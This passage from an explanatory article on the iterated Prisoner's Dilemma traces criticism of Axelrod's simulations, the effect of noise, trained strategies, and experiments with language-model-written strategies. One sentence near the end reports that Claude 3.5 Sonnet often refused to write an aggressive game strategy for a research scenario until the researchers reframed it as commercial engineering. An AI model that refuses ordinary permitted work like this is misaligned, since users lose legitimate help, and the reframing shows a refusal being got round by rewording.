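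Some of the criticism concerned Axelrod's earlier ecological simulation. Bruce Linster repeated it and found that a mixture of strategies survived. Tit for Tat was the most common, but it made up only a little more than a sixth of the mixture. Axelrod had tried six starting mixtures, and Tit for Tat came out most numerous in five. When Linster explored the possible starting mixtures systematically, Tit for Tat came out most numerous only about a quarter of the time. When he started with all 26 automata of at most two states, the most common survivor was usually Grim, which cooperates until the other player defects and then defects forever.

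Binmore's objection to niceness relied on work by Daniel Probst, who ran very large numbers of evolutionary simulations for very long periods. Strategies like Tit for Tat did well at first, but "mean machines", which start by defecting, won in the long run. The simplest is Tat for Tit, which defects until the other player also defects, then cooperates until the other player defects again. Two of them defect once and cooperate for the rest of the game, so each earns 451 points in 151 moves, 2 fewer than each player in a Tit for Tat pair.

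Against each other, however, Tat for Tit and Tit for Tat fall into a three-round cycle and average only about 2 points a round. Each does better against its own kind, so whichever begins with more than about half the population will take over, which is Binmore's main point about starting conditions. Tat for Tit doesn't need victims, so Axelrod's argument that strategies that defect first would eliminate the victims they lived on and then decline is right for constant defectors but not for Tat for Tit. Unlike Tit for Tat, it is also protected against unconditional cooperators drifting into its population, because it exploits them for the whole game.

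Binmore compares Probst's mean machines with the eleven runs that had beaten Tit for Tat. The comparison is not quite right, because those strategies evolved against fixed opponents and succeeded by exploiting one of them. Probst's result bears more directly on the ten co-evolution runs, which Binmore does not discuss. Tat for Tit can itself be displaced, as Boyd and Lorberbaum's theorem implies. With Axelrod's payoffs, a constant defector scores exactly 451 against Tat for Tit, the same as Tat for Tit scores against itself, and does better than Tat for Tit against another defector.

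Axelrod has a reasonable reply to the theorem. He claimed that reciprocity is robust, which does not require any one strategy to last forever. Hoffmann points out that Axelrod knew cooperation was only one of many possible outcomes and wanted to find the conditions that favor it. Tit for Two Tats, Grim and Tat for Tit all cooperate depending on what the other player does, so when they succeed, conditional cooperation still succeeds. The reply works less well for niceness and forgiveness, which Axelrod had also counted among the reasons for Tit for Tat's success, because Probst's mean machines were not nice and Grim does not forgive.

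### Mistakes

Boyd and Lorberbaum's argument depends on ties between strategies, which mistakes can break. If players sometimes defect by accident, an unconditional cooperator no longer behaves exactly like Tit for Tat, and selection can favor one over the other. In *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game*, Boyd proved that a pure strategy can be evolutionarily stable if mistakes are always possible and the strategy is the best response to itself after every possible sequence of moves. Hoffmann and a colleague likewise found that the swings between cooperation and defection in Hoffmann's simulations stopped when they added noise.

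Tit for Tat performs badly when players make mistakes. One accidental defection between two Tit for Tat players makes them retaliate in turn until another mistake changes the pattern. Ioannou (2013), in *Coevolution Of Finite Automata With Errors*, shows that in the long run such a pair spends a quarter of its time in each of the four outcomes. Each player averages (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25 points a round instead of 3, however rare the mistakes are, provided the game is long enough. When Ioannou evolved automata against one another, populations stayed varied and responsive at low error rates, but above a threshold they converged on constant defection.

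Axelrod had tested the effect of noise by rerunning his first tournament with a 1 percent chance of misperceiving a move, and Tit for Tat still won. But in a 2012 retrospective on his early work, he acknowledged that he had underrated the problem and wrote that some generosity or contrition would correct it. A generous player sometimes cooperates after the other player defects. For Axelrod's payoffs, a formula that Brembs reports gives the best rate as one time in three, which would end a round of mutual retaliation after about three moves on average. A contrite player who has defected by mistake accepts the other's retaliation without retaliating in turn, so cooperation resumes after a single punishment.

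## Later machine-made strategies for the same game

Axelrod had eight fixed opponents and enough computing time to score 1,000 strategies in a run. Thirty years later, researchers had Axelrod-Python, a free software library of more than 200 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, many of them from published papers. Harper, Knight and colleagues used the library to train new strategies against more than 170 opponents in *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017).

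### Training against 170 opponents

They trained several kinds of strategy, including lookup tables like Axelrod's, finite automata with up to sixteen states, and small neural networks. The networks turn seventeen facts about the match, such as the latest moves and the number of defections so far, into a choice between C and D.

For most of these they used an evolutionary algorithm with mutation and crossover, by default with a population of 40 over 500 generations. It carried ten strategies over from each generation to the next, so it could not lose the best one by chance, as Axelrod's could. For tables that hold probabilities instead of fixed moves, they used a particle swarm, in which many candidate settings move toward the best ones found so far.

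The most successful result was a lookup table called EvolvedLookerUp2_2_2. The three numbers stand for the opponent's first two moves, the opponent's last two and the player's own last two. Six moves with two possibilities each give 64 entries, as many as Axelrod's code had for both players' last three moves. The table leaves out the third-last round and instead uses the opponent's first two moves throughout the game, whereas Axelrod's strategies no longer had a record of those moves by the sixth move.

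The strategy in effect has four tables of sixteen entries, one for each way an opponent can play the first two rounds. It always cooperates on the first move, so any defection by the opponent in those rounds is unprovoked, and the strategy can treat that opponent differently for the rest of the match. Tables that included opening moves generally did better than those without them, and Harper and colleagues concluded that first impressions matter in this game.

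They then held a tournament of 176 strategies with 200 moves a match. Because 53 of the entrants made some moves at random, they repeated it 50,000 times. The eleven strategies with the highest median scores were all trained ones. Tit for Tat never won. The table shows average points a move for some of the leaders, along with their results in a second tournament where each move had a 5 percent chance of being flipped:

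| Strategy | Type | No noise | 5% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvolvedLookerUp2_2_2 | Trained table | 2.955 | Outside the top 15 |
| Evolved HMM 5 | Trained automaton with random transitions | 2.954 | 2.392 |
| Evolved FSM 16 | Trained automaton | 2.952 | 2.375 |
| Evolved ANN 5 Noise 05 | Neural network trained with noise | 2.864 | 2.534 |
| DBS | Designed by people to handle noise | 2.857 | 2.573 |

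### Why the winners did not defect first

Axelrod's highest-scoring strategies opened with a defection, but the best strategies here never defected first. They exploited weak opponents, but only those that defected first. Several of the training opponents retaliate harshly, which Harper and colleagues suggest may explain why the strategies did not become more exploitative.

A rough calculation supports this. A cooperative player scores 600 points over 200 moves against Grim, which responds to any defection by defecting for the rest of the game. A player who defects on the first move can get at most 204, which is 5 for the first round and 1 for each of the rest. Against an unconditional cooperator, a player who always defects scores 1,000 points instead of 600. An early defector therefore loses about as many points against one opponent like Grim as it gains against one completely exploitable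 opponent. Most of Axelrod's eight representatives, by contrast, went back to cooperating after an opening defection, so a player lost few points by testing them.

The number of opponents also matters. The representative that Axelrod's best strategies exploited probably carried 12 to 22 percent of the total weight in his scoring formula. In a tournament of 176, each opponent accounts for less than 1 percent of a strategy's score, so a way of exploiting only one of them is hardly worth having if it worsens the results against any of the others.

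The training objective also mattered. When Harper and colleagues rewarded strategies for taking over a population instead of for scoring points, two of the resulting strategies used a "handshake", an opening sequence of moves that lets copies of a strategy recognize each other. Both were among the strategies that outscored the most opponents in individual matches, but neither was among the fifteen highest scorers overall. Constant defection outscored about 162 of its 175 opponents, while EvolvedLookerUp2_2_2 outscored only about 48.

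The tournament was not an independent test, because most of the trained strategies' opponents had also been available for training, though DBS and several others had joined the library later. Specializing against 170 opponents is harder than against eight, but a high score against the training pool still doesn't show how a strategy would do against opponents it hadn't trained against. Harper and colleagues acknowledge that the best settings depend on the pool of opponents and that the top rankings sometimes change as the library grows.

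In the noisy tournament, EvolvedLookerUp2_2_2 dropped out of the top fifteen, while two strategies trained with noise came second and third, behind DBS. Accidental defections are hard to tell from deliberate ones in a short record of recent moves. EvolvedLookerUp2_2_2's permanent record of its opponent's first two moves may have made this worse. With 5 percent noise, at least one of those moves is flipped in about one match in ten, and the strategy then chooses its moves using a misleading record until the match ends.

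### Axelrod's second tournament, run again

Knight and colleagues put the trained strategies into a field that included the original programs from Axelrod's second tournament. They first ran the original 63 programs by themselves 25,000 times, and the results varied because some programs make random choices. Tit for Tat won about 63 percent of the time. A program by Otto Borufsen, which had come third in Axelrod's tournament, won another 31 percent. It plays much like Tit for Tat but has ways to escape repeated retaliation, and every 25 moves it checks whether the opponent seems to be playing at random or mostly defecting. Tit for Tat was thus the most likely winner of Axelrod's tournament, but another program could well have won with different random numbers.

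The field suited Tit for Tat because the programs cooperated on 75 percent of their moves on average, and the best cooperated almost perfectly with one another. Knight and colleagues also calculated who would have won if Axelrod had received up to four more entries, trying every combination of 209 strategies from the library. Tit for Tat won 85 percent of the tournaments with one newcomer, 72 percent with two, 61 percent with three and 75 percent with four.

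When all 209 library strategies joined the 63 originals, trained strategies took eleven of the top thirteen places. EvolvedLookerUp2_2_2 came first again, with 2.802 points a move. Borufsen's program, the best of the originals, came sixteenth, so Tit for Tat, also an original, finished lower. This is limited evidence that the trained strategies can cope with a changed field, because about three-quarters of the entrants came from the library that had supplied the training opponents.

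Adding a 1 percent chance of flipping each move changed the ranking of the original field considerably and pushed Tit for Tat out of the top ten. Average cooperation fell from 75 to 65 percent. The new winner cooperated 61 percent of the time and Tit for Tat 70 percent. Knight and colleagues point out that this test is not entirely fair to the entrants, many of whom would probably have written their programs differently if they had known that moves could be flipped.

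Some of the neglected programs did well when noise was added. In the field of 272, the best original program came sixteenth without noise, fifth with 1 percent noise and third with 5 percent. The neglected programs' more elaborate rules had been of little use in 1980, when the other programs were mostly cooperative and made no mistakes.

### Revised advice

Axelrod had attributed Tit for Tat's success to five properties. Three members of Knight's team had published a different list of winning traits in 2024, and the leading strategies in the field of 272 fit it better than they fit Axelrod's:

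| Axelrod's advice | Revised advice |
|---|---|
| Do not be envious | Be a little envious |
| Be nice | Be nice if there is no noise or if matches are long |
| Be provocable and forgiving | Reciprocate both cooperation and defection, with quick retaliation in short matches and generosity under noise |
| Be simple | It is fine to be clever |
| | Adapt to how cooperative the field is |

Envy here means trying to outscore the other player. Tit for Tat never outscores its opponent in a match, whereas EvolvedLookerUp2_2_2 outscored more than a quarter of its opponents in the 2017 tournament. Its high total came mainly from mutual cooperation, but it also gained some points from opponents whose scores Tit for Tat would only have matched.

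Axelrod's advice to be simple has held up worst. He valued simplicity partly because opponents could easily understand a simple strategy and learn to cooperate with it. But most programs in these tournaments follow fixed rules, so they respond to a complicated strategy that behaves cooperatively the same way they respond to a simple one. Reciprocity is on both lists, but in the revised version the right amount of retaliation and forgiveness depends on the length of the match and the level of noise.

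### Strategies written by language models

Large language models can write a strategy when asked, without training on the game. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to describe strategies in words, and GPT-4o then turned the descriptions into Python programs. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for each phrasing of the request.

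The cooperative and neutral strategies mostly cooperated first and then followed something close to Tit for Tat, while the aggressive ones typically defected first. Against eleven standard human-written strategies, the cooperative and neutral ones did well and the aggressive ones did badly.

Willis and colleagues then simulated competition in populations of twelve players. Each player had one of the three attitudes and drew a random strategy of that kind for every match. The simulation used a Moran process: at each step, a copy of one player, chosen with probability proportional to its score, replaced another player chosen at random. This continued until every player had the same attitude. If attitudes had no effect on scores, each attitude's chance of taking over would equal its starting share of the population.

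The strategies stayed fixed and selection changed only how many players held each attitude, so the design resembles Axelrod's ecological simulation more than his genetic algorithm.

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, repeated the design with four newer models and raised the number of runs in each condition from 100 to 500. The table shows how often the aggressive attitude took over when the researchers used the plainest request. Populations began either balanced or with eight aggressive players out of twelve, and noise means a 10 percent chance that a move was flipped:

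| Model | Balanced | Balanced, noise | Aggressive majority | Aggressive majority, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Expected if attitude had no effect* | *33%* | *33%* | *67%* | *67%* |
| GPT-4o | 14% | 16% | 66% | 59% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4% | 15% | 36% | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 24% | 12% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 20% | 24% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 31% | 36% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% | 14% | 22% | 52% |

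Without noise, aggression usually did much worse than chance. The exception was GPT-4o with an aggressive majority, where its aggressive strategies were the best reply to one another. With noise, cooperation lost most of its advantage if aggressive players began in the majority.

These results depend on how good the aggressive strategies were. When the researchers had the models criticize and rewrite their own strategies, the aggressive ones improved. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, this raised the share of aggressive takeovers from 2 to 23 percent in balanced populations and from 12 to 59 percent in those with an aggressive majority. But the rewritten strategies also cooperated more. Two of them earned an average of 2.43 points a round against each other, compared with 1.00 before, so an entirely "aggressive" population could still be fairly cooperative.

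Differences between companies are harder to interpret. Zúñiga Bolívar had each company's model turn its own strategy descriptions into code, so a difference in results could reflect programming skill as well as choice of strategy. The cooperative tendency may also depend on the setting. Zúñiga Bolívar reports that Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, found that newer models made collective outcomes worse in larger populations with a different form of selection.

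### The return of preconceptions

Axelrod asked whether reciprocity would succeed if people's expectations did not shape the strategies. Experiments with strategies written by language models cannot answer this, because the models are trained on text that includes decades of writing about Tit for Tat. Entrants to Axelrod's second tournament were similarly placed, since they knew that Tit for Tat had won the first.

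Willis and colleagues tried to get around this by disguising the game, for instance as a negotiation over trade protocols. The models still appeared to recognize its structure and proposed strategies from game theory. The disguise was only partial, since the models later received a description of the actual game and had to adapt their plans to it. The models' training in how to behave also affected what they wrote. Claude 3.5 Sonnet often refused to write an aggressive strategy for a scenario in which researchers could hide their findings from a colleague, until Willis and colleagues changed the setting to commercial engineering.

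Other researchers have had language models choose each move directly. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, Singh (2025) entered them in a tournament with 240 established strategies. The models performed about as well as the best of these, and sometimes better. They were nice, provocable and generous, much as Axelrod advised.

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, argue that language models' play involves more than memorization. They ran seven evolutionary tournaments, most of them with models from Google and OpenAI alongside ten classic strategies. Each match had a fixed chance of ending after every round, and the models knew that chance. When it was 10 percent, the more advanced Gemini and OpenAI models cooperated on 85 and 88 percent of their moves. When it was 75 percent, Gemini cooperated on 2 percent and OpenAI's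 model on 96 percent. In that tournament, Gemini grew from two of the 24 players to sixteen, and OpenAI's model died out.

Gemini's change made sense. With a 75 percent chance of ending after each round, a match lasts 1.33 rounds on average, so constant defection against Tit for Tat earns about 5.3 points, while constant cooperation earns 4. Payne and Alloui-Cros take this kind of adjustment as evidence of reasoning, since the models could not look up the best strategy for a new mixture of opponents and an uncertain ending.

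Their experiment shows that at least one model adapted its play, but it doesn't remove the influence of what the models had read. The same literature includes the standard result that cooperation is less advantageous when a match will probably end soon. In their written explanations, the models often identified the classic strategy they were facing, which would be difficult without prior knowledge of those strategies. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, so the population changes could partly be luck.

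### Rewriting strategies

A language model can also revise a strategy after seeing how it performed, which is closer to what Axelrod's algorithm did. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had pairs of Kimi K2 players write programs for a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player then saw the other's code and the results and wrote a new program, for ten versions in all. The programs became simpler and settled on variants of Tit for Tat.

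In a second game, where players move around a grid collecting colored coins, the programs became more complicated instead. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner note that Tit for Tat appears often in training data, while the coin game has no familiar solution. The difference is consistent with the model reusing a familiar strategy from its training data. But Tit for Tat is also a good strategy for the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the coin game needs longer programs in any case.

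No selection took place during this rewriting. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner afterwards calculated from the players' average scores which kinds would spread. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both a population told to cooperate and one told to deceive were stable, so the outcome depended on the starting mixture.

*Beyond Static Evaluation* (2026) combines rewriting with selection, but for a capture-the-flag game. The method starts from four handwritten strategies and favors high-scoring programs as parents, but gives less-tested ones a chance. A language model receives a parent program and its results against each opponent, then writes a complete new version. Axelrod's random mutations, by contrast, used no information about why a strategy had scored well or badly.

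A model's informed changes may speed up the search, but they make its results harder to explain. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) raises the possibility that a model steers programs toward forms that are common in its training data. If a population then converges, selection may not be the reason. The paper therefore proposes studying repeated rewriting without selection.

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes that has the same problem. Language models played a game about giving to others for ten generations. The better-scoring half of each generation survived, and newcomers wrote their strategies after getting advice from the survivors. Cooperation rose among players based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell among those based on GPT-4o. Vallinder and Hughes could not rule out that a bias in how the newcomers wrote strategies had caused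 these changes. The market study therefore adds a comparison without selection.

Axelrod needed such a comparison less. Without selection, his random mutations would have favored neither C nor D at any position, so they could not have produced reciprocity in run after run. A language model asked to rewrite a Prisoner's Dilemma strategy, however, might well produce Tit for Tat even if scores did not affect which strategies survived.
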